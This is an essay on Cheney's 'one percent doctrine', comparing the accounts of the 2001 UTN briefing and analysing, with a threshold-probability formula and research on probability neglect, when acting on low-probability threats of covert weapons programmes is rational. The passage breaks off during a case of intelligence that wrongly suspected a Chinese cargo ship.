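# The one percent doctrine and acting on low-probability threats of covert capability

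## What Cheney said in November 2001 and how the rule was applied

The one percent doctrine, which some writers call the Cheney doctrine, is the rule that a small chance of hostile weapons capability calls for the same response as certainty. It comes from a remark that US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly made in late November 2001, when CIA officers told him that retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), by the journalist Ron Suskind, publicized the remark.

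The rule concerns covert capability, meaning a weapon, or the means to build one, that a state or group hides from others. An example is a uranium enrichment plant that a government builds under a mountain and never declares to inspectors. Outsiders seldom have proof of such a plant while they can still stop it, so leaders have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence when a government suspects that a rival is secretly training systems beyond an agreed limit but has little evidence and little time.

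### The scientists who met bin Laden

Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN) began in June 2000 as a Pakistani charity for relief work and investment in Afghanistan, then under Taliban rule. Its founders, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, had spent their careers in Pakistan's nuclear establishment. Albright and Higgins (2002) give the fullest public account of them in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*. Mahmood had helped to start the country's uranium enrichment project and had designed the Khushab reactor, which can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. Majeed was an expert in nuclear fuels. Pakistani officials later stressed that neither man had worked on producing nuclear weapons. Albright and Higgins thought this argument especially weak, because earlier illicit programmes had gained so much from people with no such experience.

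Mahmood's opinions worried his superiors. He believed that Pakistan's nuclear capability belonged to all Muslims, and he wanted the country to produce enough weapon-grade material to supply other Islamic nations. He had also written a book on the physical mechanism of Doomsday, and papers proposing that djinn could solve the energy crisis. He left the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in 1999, after campaigning against the treaty banning nuclear tests and after Pakistani intelligence recommended moving him to a desk job. His charity printed textbooks, distributed relief goods and had nearly finished a flour mill by May 2001, and it also planned to mine uranium.

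Shortly before September 11, a friendly intelligence service told the CIA that UTN hoped to help al-Qaeda build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, described what followed in *At the Center of the Storm*, a memoir written with his former spokesman (Tenet and Harlow, 2007). A senior CIA officer asked the head of Libyan intelligence whether he had heard of UTN. He replied that the group had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon and that Libya had refused. The CIA believed him because it knew that Libya was already buying from a better supplier, the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Then, in the autumn, a Western service passed on a source's report that Mahmood and Majeed had sat round a campfire in Afghanistan in August 2001 with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and discussed how to build a nuclear device. The setting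 is uncertain, since Suskind puts the campfire in Kandahar, while Pakistani officials told the *Washington Post* of two or three days of talks at a compound in Kabul.

At American request, Pakistan detained Mahmood and Majeed on October 23, 2001, a month before Cheney spoke. According to press accounts, it detained the rest of UTN's board at the same time. The questioning was deferential, the suspects went home in the evenings, and they admitted nothing. After Kabul fell on November 13, journalists and coalition forces searched UTN's houses in the city. They found gas masks, papers on anthrax, a small bag of white powder that was evidently not anthrax, and a whiteboard with sketches of a high-altitude balloon that could apparently spread anthrax or cyanide.

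### Two versions of the briefing

According to Suskind, Tenet and a briefer presented the findings to Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. Cheney called the prospect a "low-probability, high-impact event" and admitted that he did not know how to deal with one. Before the briefing ended, he said that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it ...". He added that the point was neither analysis nor "finding a preponderance of evidence".

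Tenet and Harlow give a different account, in which President George W. Bush was also present and Tenet brought Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, his chief for weapons of mass destruction, and a senior analyst. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The analyst answered that a traditional assessment would be "probably not", but that he could not promise it. Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance that they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

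In Suskind's version, Cheney is talking about help with building a bomb, and in Tenet's, about possession of a finished one. The versions differ more in the action they call for. Pursuing a lead as if it were true is roughly what investigators do with any lead that frightens them, whereas a response fit for certainty could be anything up to war. Tenet and Harlow also complain that people have misread the remark. In their view, Cheney meant the rule only for weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists, where they thought he was "absolutely right", and not for every threat to national security. They say he did not mean that officials should ignore contrary evidence.

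Cheney probably did name the figure of one percent at a briefing on this subject in late November 2001, since both accounts say so and Tenet was there. His exact words are less certain. Neither account comes from Cheney, and Suskind reconstructs conversations at which he was not present. The Christian Science Monitor's review *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* found most of Suskind's inside stories plausible but noted that they came "rarely with a hint of attribution". Tenet published his version more than five years after the event, when Suskind's was already famous. His memory of White House conversations was also unsteady. Columbia Journalism Review traced how he questioned, then admitted, then could not recall having called the case on Iraq's weapons a "slam dunk". The two accounts are not clearly independent either, since Suskind's book, according to the Washington Monthly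 review *The One Percent Doctrine*, tells the story from the point of view of Tenet and other senior CIA managers.

The words "in terms of our response", which have tended to drop out in retelling, limit Cheney's claim to conduct. If Suskind has him right, Cheney was saying that the government should act as it would if it were certain the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, not that they certainly were or that anyone should believe so. The South China Morning Post's review of *The One Percent Doctrine* quoted him without those words, which makes a rule about action read more like a rule about belief.

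### What the government did, and what it learned

Tenet flew to Islamabad at once, arriving on December 1. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, objected that these were men hiding in caves, and that his experts thought a bomb was well beyond their abilities. Tenet told him the experts were wrong. He asked Musharraf to investigate UTN more aggressively, look into certain people in Pakistan's army and intelligence service, and take an inventory of the country's nuclear material. Musharraf agreed.

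American specialists then joined the questioning and gave the suspects polygraph tests. According to Tenet and Harlow, Mahmood now confirmed the August meeting and produced a rough, hand-drawn bomb design of the kind he had shown to al-Qaeda's leaders. He had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. Bin Laden asked what would happen if al-Qaeda already had it, and Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical. Albright and Higgins report a Pakistani account in which bin Laden claimed to have some radiological material from an Uzbek militant group, and the scientists told him that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it.

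On December 20 Bush froze the assets of UTN and three of its directors (White House, *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism*, 2001). The next day, in *Statement on Pakistan Extremist Groups* (2001), he said that UTN claimed to feed the needy but "provided information about nuclear weapons" to al-Qaeda. Pakistani officials concluded that Mahmood and Majeed had broken their oath of secrecy, which could have meant seven years in prison. In January 2002 they decided not to charge the two men, reportedly because a trial would embarrass the country and might expose nuclear secrets, but kept them under conditions close to house arrest. Mahmood had failed about half a dozen polygraph tests, which he blamed on his age and blood pressure. He said that he had met bin Laden only to ask for $3 million for development projects.

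Albright and Higgins judged that the evidence favoured the scientists' guilt. They thought the scientists had given al-Qaeda a road map to a weapon and had apparently recruited colleagues who knew more. But they also judged al-Qaeda's nuclear programme "rather primitive" in 2001, and thought UTN had not equipped the group to make a bomb by that October, even if the group had held enough plutonium or uranium. Peter Bergen later wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center that no evidence showed the nuclear effort had gone beyond talk, and that US government analysts had concluded as early as 2002 that al-Qaeda had almost certainly not acquired a weapon.

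Others look at where the effort was heading. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's inquiry, argued in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that the threat had been real and that the American response to September 11 may have broken up al-Qaeda's weapons programmes. Harmouch (2026) writes that al-Qaeda might have bought or built a workable device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and won Pakistan's help. Nobody can rule that out, but al-Qaeda would have needed to find fissile material, and Albright and Higgins expected the group to depend on foreign sources for many years.

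The suspicion that prompted Cheney's remark was partly right. The meeting had taken place and the scientists had talked about weapons, but the bomb did not exist. The government could have made two kinds of error. A false accusation means naming, punishing or attacking a party that has no hidden programme, as the government would have done by freezing UTN's money if UTN had only printed textbooks and milled flour. A miss means failing to act on a real hidden programme, as would have happened if the CIA had shelved the campfire report while UTN found bomb designers for al-Qaeda. Cheney's rule guards against misses but accepts more false accusations. Acting against UTN risked little harm, because the government could have reversed most of its response, which consisted of an urgent flight, interrogations and frozen bank accounts. The interrogations also produced knowledge that the government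 had lacked. This response fits Tenet's "pursue it" at least as well as it fits Suskind's version.

### The remark and the public doctrine

Bush announced a readiness to strike first, but never a one percent threshold. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," he told cadets at West Point on June 1, 2002. His administration argued in that September's National Security Strategy that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for anticipatory action, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

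The administration called this preemption, but a policy of acting before threats "fully materialize" also included a good deal of prevention. Preemption is the use of force against an attack that leaders believe is imminent, such as bombing enemy aircraft while their crews arm them for a raid. Prevention is the use of force against a threat that may arise later, such as bombing a half-built reactor that could yield bomb material in five years. Rice later stretched the idea of imminence explicitly, saying in Fox News' *Rice Suggests Former CIA Director's 'Slam Dunk' Comment Was Clear Idea* that it is not about whether somebody will strike tomorrow but about whether "you're in a stronger position today". By that test, which is far looser than the legal ones, almost any rival whose power is growing poses an imminent threat.

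Yet the published strategy did not go as far as Cheney reportedly did. It called for tolerating uncertainty about when and where an enemy would attack, while Cheney's remark concerned uncertainty about whether a threat existed at all. The strategy also set no probability, and it stated that the United States would not use force in every case. A reader could accept all of it and still want good evidence that a weapons programme existed.

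Suskind nonetheless calls the remark a standard that framed the administration's actions "for years to come", and critics saw its clearest use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The link between the remark and later policy is Suskind's interpretation, but it is plausible because Cheney had great influence over foreign policy in those years. But that influence had limits. In June 2007, Cheney urged Bush to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Cheney wrote in his memoir, Dawn reported, that Bush asked whether anyone in the room agreed with the vice president, and no one raised a hand. Cheney attributed the others' caution to the bad intelligence on Iraq.

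### Early objections

Suskind criticized the rule for separating action from analysis. He told The American Prospect that it made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. Washington Monthly's reviewer argued that nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, so a government with that threshold can act whenever it likes and has no reason to spend time on analysis. The administration had clearly not treated every one percent threat as certain, and the reviewer concluded that the rule really served as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis.

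This is partly right, but it overstates what the rule can do. Judging whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million still takes analysis, and someone still has to choose the response. In the UTN case, analysis continued at full strength after Cheney spoke. CIA and FBI officers and dozens of foreign services spent months following leads in what Tenet and Harlow describe as an attempt to prove a negative. But under Cheney's rule an analyst's "probably not" becomes a reason to act, when under an ordinary standard of evidence it would be a reason to hold back. Officials who already want to act can use this to justify doing so.

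In June 2006, the pseudonymous blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) accused the administration of applying the doctrine selectively, in *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*. The blogger had read reviews of Suskind's book but not yet the book itself. The post accepted that it was reasonable to take a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion very seriously, but argued that the administration did so only when it suited. The administration had done almost nothing to tighten security at the ports, the most likely entry point for a smuggled bomb, and even less for chemical and nuclear plants, the blogger wrote. It was unprepared when the New Orleans levees failed, although experts had warned for decades that they would. On climate change, it seemed to follow a "ninety-nine percent doctrine", assuming that a nearly certain harm would not occur.

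Tenet's narrower reading answers part of this. If Cheney meant the rule only for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, it never covered levees or the climate, but it did cover the ports. A government that treated a terrorist bomb as certain would have been opening far more shipping containers than the small share it still inspected in 2006, so its record at the ports is hard to reconcile with any version of the rule. It did take some steps that fit the rule. Tenet and Harlow recall the Energy Department quietly sending radiation detectors to New York because of unconfirmed rumours.

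The blogger, Anonymous Liberal, also argued that by treating a remote chance that Saddam Hussein would arm al-Qaeda as a certainty, the administration had tied down its army, damaged its credibility and left itself without good options against North Korea and Iran, which were both closer to a bomb. This objection would hold even if a government applied the rule evenly, because money, troops and attention are limited, and using them on one threat changes the odds of the others.

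## What the rule tells a leader to do, and when acting on one percent is rational

Cheney's sentence can mean at least three things. On the investigation reading, which is the mildest and is close to Tenet's version, a one percent chance is enough to investigate and prepare. Leaders would have officers question the suspects, ask allies what they know and count the nuclear material. On the stakes reading, a one percent chance can also be enough to act against the suspects, if the possible loss is large enough compared with the harm the action might do. On the certainty reading, which takes Suskind's wording literally, leaders respond to a one percent chance exactly as they would to proof.

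The certainty reading is the only one that calls for the same response at every probability from one percent up. Under the other readings, investigators put more people on a lead that looks forty percent likely than on one that looks one percent likely, and leaders who weigh the stakes will accept measures at forty percent that they would refuse at one.

### Treating one percent as a hundred

The rule gives a leader no way to rank two threats by likelihood. Suppose the CIA sees a one percent chance that one group has a bomb and a forty percent chance that another does, but has enough officers to pursue only one group properly. Almost anyone would pursue the second group, but a leader who treats both threats as certain has no reason to prefer it.

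The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave a real example in a 2008 review for the London Review of Books. American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding attack plans in the pixels of ordinary digital pictures. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, and the public alert level repeatedly rose from yellow to orange. By Waldron's account, the suspicion had almost no basis. He compared the security services to the mathematician John Nash, who in his illness found coded threats in magazines and had "no way of ordering priorities".

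The rule also fails when guarding against one threat makes another worse. Tenet had asked Musharraf to investigate people in his own army and intelligence service. If pressing him harder had carried a one percent chance of a coup that would put Pakistan's weapons in worse hands, then under the certainty reading the American president would have had to treat al-Qaeda's bomb as certain if he held back and the coup as certain if he pushed. Both choices would break the rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the point generally in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), in a passage quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He imagines a government that forbids every course of action with a one percent chance of significant harm, and he expects paralysis, since even doing nothing might break the rule.

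Oddly, the rule's answer also depends on how analysts divide up the threat. If each of five retired scientists has a 0.4 percent chance of helping al-Qaeda, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them is helping is about two percent. A leader following the rule would therefore respond in full if analysts assessed the five men as a group, but not at all if they assessed each man separately.

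The certainty reading also extends well beyond intelligence work. Waldron observes that many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is ticking. If being certain that a prisoner knows this would justify torture, then under Cheney's rule a one percent chance would justify it too. The same reasoning applies to anything else a leader would do only with proof, including going to war.

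### The threshold probability

The stakes reading requires a threshold for how large the stakes must be to justify acting. Let p be the chance that the hidden programme is real, and L the loss if it is real and no one acts against it. Acting prevents a share e of that loss, so e is 1 for an action that always works and 0.5 for one that works half the time. Acting also causes a loss K, whether or not the programme exists. If the target is innocent, the false accusation adds a further loss F.

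The expected loss from doing nothing is pL. The expected loss from acting has three parts: the cost of the action itself, the share of the loss it fails to prevent, and the harm done if the target is innocent.

K + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)F

Acting is the better choice when this sum is smaller than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves K + (1 − p)F < peL, and collecting the terms in p gives the condition:

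p > (K + F) / (eL + F)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the chance of a hidden programme above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. Most of its terms are familiar from debates about regulation. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the harm that prevention would avert, the likelihood that prevention will work and its cost, which correspond to L, e and K. Counting F separately is important for a suspected weapons programme because the action affects people who may have done nothing.

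The simplest case is an action that always works and causes no loss in itself. The threshold is then F/(L + F), which is one percent when L is 99 times F. If one of a hundred suspicions is correct, a government that acts on all of them avoids L once and incurs F ninety-nine times. If L is only nine times F, the threshold rises to 10 percent. If L and F are equal, meaning a false accusation does as much harm as a miss, the right threshold is 50 percent, roughly the "preponderance of evidence" standard that Cheney reportedly dismissed.

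Few actions always work. With K still at zero, the threshold changes as follows:

| Size of L | Action always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = F | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| L = 9F | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| L = 99F | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| L = 999F | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

A leader who doubts that bombs will reach a buried plant therefore needs much better evidence than one who is sure they will. The cost of acting, K, also raises the threshold. If L is 99F and the action always works, raising K from zero to F doubles the threshold from one percent to two. If K is larger than eL, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and acting is a mistake even if the programme certainly exists.

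Treating the threat as certain means setting p to 1, which reduces the condition to eL > K and eliminates F. A leader who reasons this way exaggerates the threat and also ignores what happens if the suspicion is wrong.

The response to UTN, the scientists' charity, easily passes the test. Freezing an innocent charity's bank accounts does real harm, but far less than a nuclear explosion. Even if the freeze would have prevented only one percent of the expected loss, a one percent probability that the threat was real would have been enough to justify it if L was at least 9,900 times F, which is easy to believe when L is the destruction of a city.

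The arithmetic is quite different for a war. If a mistaken invasion would kill 100,000 people, L has to be as bad as 9.9 million deaths before a one percent suspicion justifies it, even assuming that the invasion always works and does no other harm. If the threat is a terrorist bomb that would kill 300,000 people, the threshold is 25 percent. Even that is too low, because L is an average and some governments build weapons but never use them. If only one real programme in ten would end in an attack, L is a tenth of the damage the attack would do.

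According to Waldron, few of those who sincerely thought Iraq might have banned weapons would have put the chance as low as one percent. They might have said one in three, or one in five. At one in five, even an action that is free and certain to work is worthwhile only if L is more than four times F. People with such estimates needed to compare the losses on each side rather than apply a one percent rule, but Cheney's wording gave them a reason to skip the comparison.

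Each possible response has its own e, K and F, and therefore its own threshold. Questioning a suspect can make sense when the probability of a threat is 0.1 percent, even if bombing his laboratory would not make sense at 30 percent. The investigation reading is so easy to accept because it applies the stakes reading to measures that take few resources and do little harm to innocent people. Because the options differ in this way, it is often a mistake to compare an attack only with doing nothing. If an inspection would settle the question with little effort or harm, an attack has to be better than inspecting first, though a leader who is short of time may not be able to inspect.

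The Cato Institute's article concedes that cost-benefit analysis requires information about the size and likelihood of harm that is often unavailable. No one can measure L for a bomb that may not exist. But a leader doesn't need exact figures to use the formula. Someone who wants to bomb a factory on a one percent suspicion is claiming that L is at least 99 times F, and colleagues can debate that claim even if nobody can prove it.

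Experts who make a cautious assumption at every step can end up with an estimate of p far above their best guess. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes this problem in environmental policy. Suppose a terrorist bomb requires a willing scientist, stolen material and a working design, and analysts' best guess is that each is 20 percent likely given the ones before. The chance of all three is then 0.8 percent. If the analysts cautiously put each at 50 percent instead, the result is 12.5 percent. A leader who then, out of caution, also sets a low threshold for acting has counted the same caution twice.

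### Precaution against pollution and against terrorists

Environmental lawyers were arguing about a similar rule well before 2001. The precautionary principle, in its basic form, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible risks. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 statement on environment and development, applies this to "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. That wording is close to the stakes reading, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how likely the harm is. Other formulations don't mention cost, such as a famous one that Lambert (2009) quotes in *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle*. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect.

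In its stronger versions, the principle also shifts the burden of proof, so that those who want to do something risky must show that it is safe. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, argue that the Bush administration's 2002 security strategy placed this burden on governments it regarded as rogue states, which had to show that they harboured no terrorists and had no weapons of mass destruction, or face a possible attack. Once the burden shifts, a lack of evidence no longer lowers p. This puts an innocent state at risk, because it has no hidden weapons to hand over and may find it hard to prove that there are none.

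Stern and Wiener compared Bush's warning about waiting for threats to materialize with a remark by Margot Wallström, then the European Union's environment commissioner. She said that someone who smells smoke doesn't wait until the house is burning down. They also noticed that the American right tended to favour precaution against foreign enemies but oppose it for food and the climate, while the left did the opposite. The blog post *One in a hundred* (2006) quotes the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who attributed the difference to ideology.

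Stern and Wiener measure precaution by how early a government acts and how stringently. On the investigation reading of Cheney's remark, a government acts early but mildly, while on the certainty reading it acts early and as harshly as proof would allow. They object that precautionary war is large and expensive, so it uses up resources that could reduce other risks, and that it creates new risks. They add that terrorists, unlike pollutants, adapt. An analysis that treats e as fixed will therefore overrate a measure that the enemy can learn to evade.

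White House reviewers already had to examine the costs and benefits of new health and environmental rules, and Stern and Wiener proposed a similar office for counterterrorism. It would consider every risk a measure raised as well as the one it was meant to lower. It is unclear whether such an office could work fast enough in a crisis, with secret evidence and a determined vice president involved.

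In December 2009 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman applied Cheney's rule to climate change. In his column, republished as Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), he credited Sunstein with noticing how closely the rule resembles the precautionary principle. His own argument was that when a problem has even a one percent probability and is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, "I buy insurance", in a passage that Climate Shifts' *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009) reproduces.

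Insurance, however, is a model for the stakes reading. A family with a one percent yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire has an expected loss of $3,000 a year, and might sensibly pay $4,000 for cover. If it treated the fire as certain, it would pay almost $300,000, or move out. Friedman did not need Cheney's rule to reach his conclusion, and the rule made his case look weaker than it was, since climate scientists put the chance of serious warming far above one percent. The blogger at Climate Shifts went further, saying that cutting emissions would bring so many other benefits that it was worth doing even if global warming was not real. If that is right, acting on a false alarm would cause no net loss, and no threshold is needed.

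Sunstein objects that simple precautionary principles account for the danger of acting too late but not for the dangers of acting, which he calls "substitute risks". A slow safety review of a new drug may prevent another thalidomide disaster, but patients can die waiting for the drug. Sunstein had already argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out both regulation and inaction. Waldron thinks the dangers of acting are obvious enough in the case of Iraq, where a war to remove a possible danger killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

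Waldron was less happy with cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein proposed in the principle's place. The method adds up gains and losses, and Waldron complained that Sunstein gave only sporadic attention to who gains and who loses. Sunstein was also reluctant to give up valuing losses by what people would pay to avoid them. A poor person cannot pay $100,000 to escape a 10 percent chance of dying of cancer, so this method assigns a lower value to a poor person's life.

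This criticism matters a great deal for hidden weapons programmes, because L usually falls mostly on the country that fears an attack, and F mostly on the people of the accused country. Suppose L is 99 times the accuser's own loss from a false accusation, and the accused country loses ten times as much as the accuser. A leader who counts only his own country's losses gets a threshold of one percent. Counting both countries' losses raises it to 10 percent. A leader may owe more to his own citizens than to foreigners, but it is hard to justify giving innocent foreigners no weight at all.

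### Irreversible harm and unknown odds

Precaution has a better defence than Cheney's wording suggests, starting with the fact that the odds are often unknown. Tenet's analyst would have had to guess at any figure behind "probably not". A leader with no value for p to put in the formula might turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that the philosopher Jon Elster explored this idea for cases where nobody can assess the probabilities. They note that strict Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, would still insist on assigning a number and using it.

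A second argument for acting is that some mistakes can't be reversed. A government that wrongly freezes a charity's money can release it and apologize, but one that wrongly waits may lose a city. Waiting is normally valuable because it brings more information, but that value disappears if the government learns the threat was real only when the attack happens. A leader who cannot say whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand therefore has good reason to take reversible precautions early.

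This defence is sound, but it does not extend to preventive war, because an attack is also irreversible. The people it kills cannot be brought back if inspectors later find that the suspected site was empty. Maximin does little to justify an attack either, because it compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of waiting, and the worst outcome of attacking a country with nuclear weapons or powerful allies may be a nuclear war. Maximin also shares the certainty reading's fault of giving a one in a million catastrophe as much weight as one with an even chance of happening.

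Complete ignorance is rare, though, and rough limits on p can be enough. Suppose analysts agree only that the chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent. Measures with a threshold below 0.1 percent are then worth taking and those with a threshold above 10 percent are not, wherever p falls in that range. The dispute about p matters only for measures with thresholds in between, where a better estimate is worth seeking.

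Sunstein warns of paralysis but also writes that "narrower and better precautionary principles can be devised". The blogger who quoted him at The Volokh Conspiracy agreed that the broad principle cannot serve as a universal guide to action, but found some of the book's alternatives ad hoc. The same worry applies to a one percent rule restricted to terrorists with nuclear weapons, as Tenet understood Cheney's. The restriction makes L enormous, which helps, but it leaves F unspecified, so a government can use the narrow rule to justify either a raid on a warehouse or the invasion of a country.

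### Vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

Waldron remarks that many people think the one percent doctrine is the only way to deal with threats of this kind. Part of its appeal may be psychological. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay surprisingly little attention to how likely it is.

His main evidence came from experiments by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one, some participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined some chance of losing $20. The probability varied between participants. For the lost $20, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the shock, it was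 $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent.

The payments to avoid losing the money are roughly sensible, although $1 is five times the expected loss of 20 cents. The payments to avoid the shock are much stranger. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but the median person offered $7, seventy times as much.

In another of the experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was the choice of 35 percent when the prize was certain, and of 70 percent when the chance of getting the chosen prize was only 1 percent. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that feelings count for more when an outcome is uncertain.

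The kiss experiment failed to replicate when Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated it with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a large project that retested 28 psychological findings in many laboratories. They found that 47 percent chose the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent chose it when it was certain, a very small difference in the opposite direction from the original. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2001 paper and marks it as failed. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, which is closer to the fear of a bomb, but their result is a good reason not to rely heavily on the original numbers.

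Other work on unpleasant outcomes also supports the idea. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students how much money they would demand to accept a shock, and told them the experiment would go ahead if their price was low enough. For a shock that same day, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance. For a shock a year later, it was $100 if certain and $50 at 1 percent. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. But the four groups had 12 to 23 students each, a few students named huge sums, and a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

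Sunstein also tested the idea on a policy question, the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. In a 2002 experiment, he asked 83 Chicago law students what they would pay to remove a risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer "eats away at the internal organs". With the plain description, the average payment was about $71 for the smaller risk and $194 for the larger one. With the gruesome description, the averages were $133 and $241. This increase was proportionally smaller, as Sunstein expected, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. When Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the study at Harvard, the average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and from $212 to $250 with the gruesome one, and the difference was statistically significant.

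The most careful of these experiments is in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). The researchers first asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as memory loss, insomnia and diarrhoea. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which the amounts the student had named replaced the side effects. The two sets of choices should have matched, but in the first study, with 40 students, people reversed their preference 46 percent of the time.

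Pachur and colleagues then asked which strategy best fitted each student's choices. About 5 percent of students seemed to avoid the worse outcome regardless of its probability when choosing about money, compared with 45 percent when choosing about side effects. In a later study with 96 students, the figures were 21 percent for money and 76 percent for side effects. That study also hid the information behind boxes on a screen, and students clicked on the probabilities about 5.5 times per choice when money was at stake but 4 times when side effects were. A further study, in which students could win hotel amenities, gave similar results. Makani et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which emotional outcomes led to poorer decisions.

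Emotion may not be the cause, however. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) suggests that people find it easier to combine a probability with a sum of money than with an outcome such as insomnia, because the sum is also a number. On either explanation, a leader may have trouble weighing a one percent chance of a destroyed city, because the outcome is both terrifying and hard to express as a number.

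The evidence that people ignore probability altogether is weaker than the evidence that they distort it. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave real electric shocks to the feet of 37 people in a brain scanner. Each person chose 60 times between a stronger, less likely shock and a weaker, more likely one. People gave too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones, but the distortion was only about as large as earlier experiments had found for hypothetical losses of money. On the standard curve for this distortion, a 1 percent chance gets roughly the weight that 4 percent deserves. The lowest probability in the experiment was one in six, so applying the curve to 1 percent is guesswork. Even so, that weight is far below what a 1 percent chance gets under the rule, which treats it as a certainty.

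Pachur and colleagues found something similar when they compared models of all their students' choices together. For choices involving side effects, a model in which people ignored probability fitted about as well as one in which they used a distorted version of it.

None of the participants had a vice president's staff of analysts, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect governments to overreact in the same way, because voters demand it, officials share the voters' feelings and politicians win credit for acting. They think that this helped to bring about the Iraq war, though they offer no test of the claim. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Sunstein pointed out that the war had already cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty it had declined to ratify, was expected to cost. He attributed the different reactions to terrorism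 and climate change more to limits on people's rationality than to considered judgement. One such limit is the tendency to fear whatever comes most vividly to mind, which *Precautions against What?* identifies as a frequent reason people fear particular risks.

Unlike the students in the experiments, who seem to have overlooked probability, Cheney named a low probability and said that it should not change the response. The experiments therefore cannot refute his rule, but they are a reason for leaders to distrust the feeling that a one percent chance of something horrible must be enough to justify acting. Better briefings may not remove that feeling. In research that Sunstein reviews, people were so much angrier about nuclear waste than about natural radon gas that the anger affected their sense of danger about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons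 with everyday risks, the anger's effect still nearly matched that of a 2,000-fold difference.

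## Programmes that were wrongly suspected and programmes that were missed

To compare a suspicion with a threshold probability, a leader needs an estimate of how likely it is that the hidden programme exists, and usually has to get it from intelligence agencies. The agencies have been badly wrong in both directions. Warships have pursued a cargo of toys because of their reports, and the agencies have overlooked most of a nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people.

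### Two Chinese cargo ships

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief intelligence analyst on China, described the case in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). He and his colleagues "thought this was solid gold intelligence", and it went into the president's daily briefing. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, insisted on stopping the cargo. Someone asked whether China was setting a trap. The CIA worried that China would remove the evidence if it learned of the suspicion, so American diplomats waited to complain until the ship had left Chinese ports.

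China replied that the ship carried no such chemicals. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list and confirmed that it was going to Iran, but they could not check its contents because the containers stood too close together for anyone to open its doors. American aircraft and warships tracked the ship while diplomats looked for a Gulf port that would let it dock. China eventually agreed to a joint inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and inspectors found no weapons ingredients in any of the ship's 600 or so containers.

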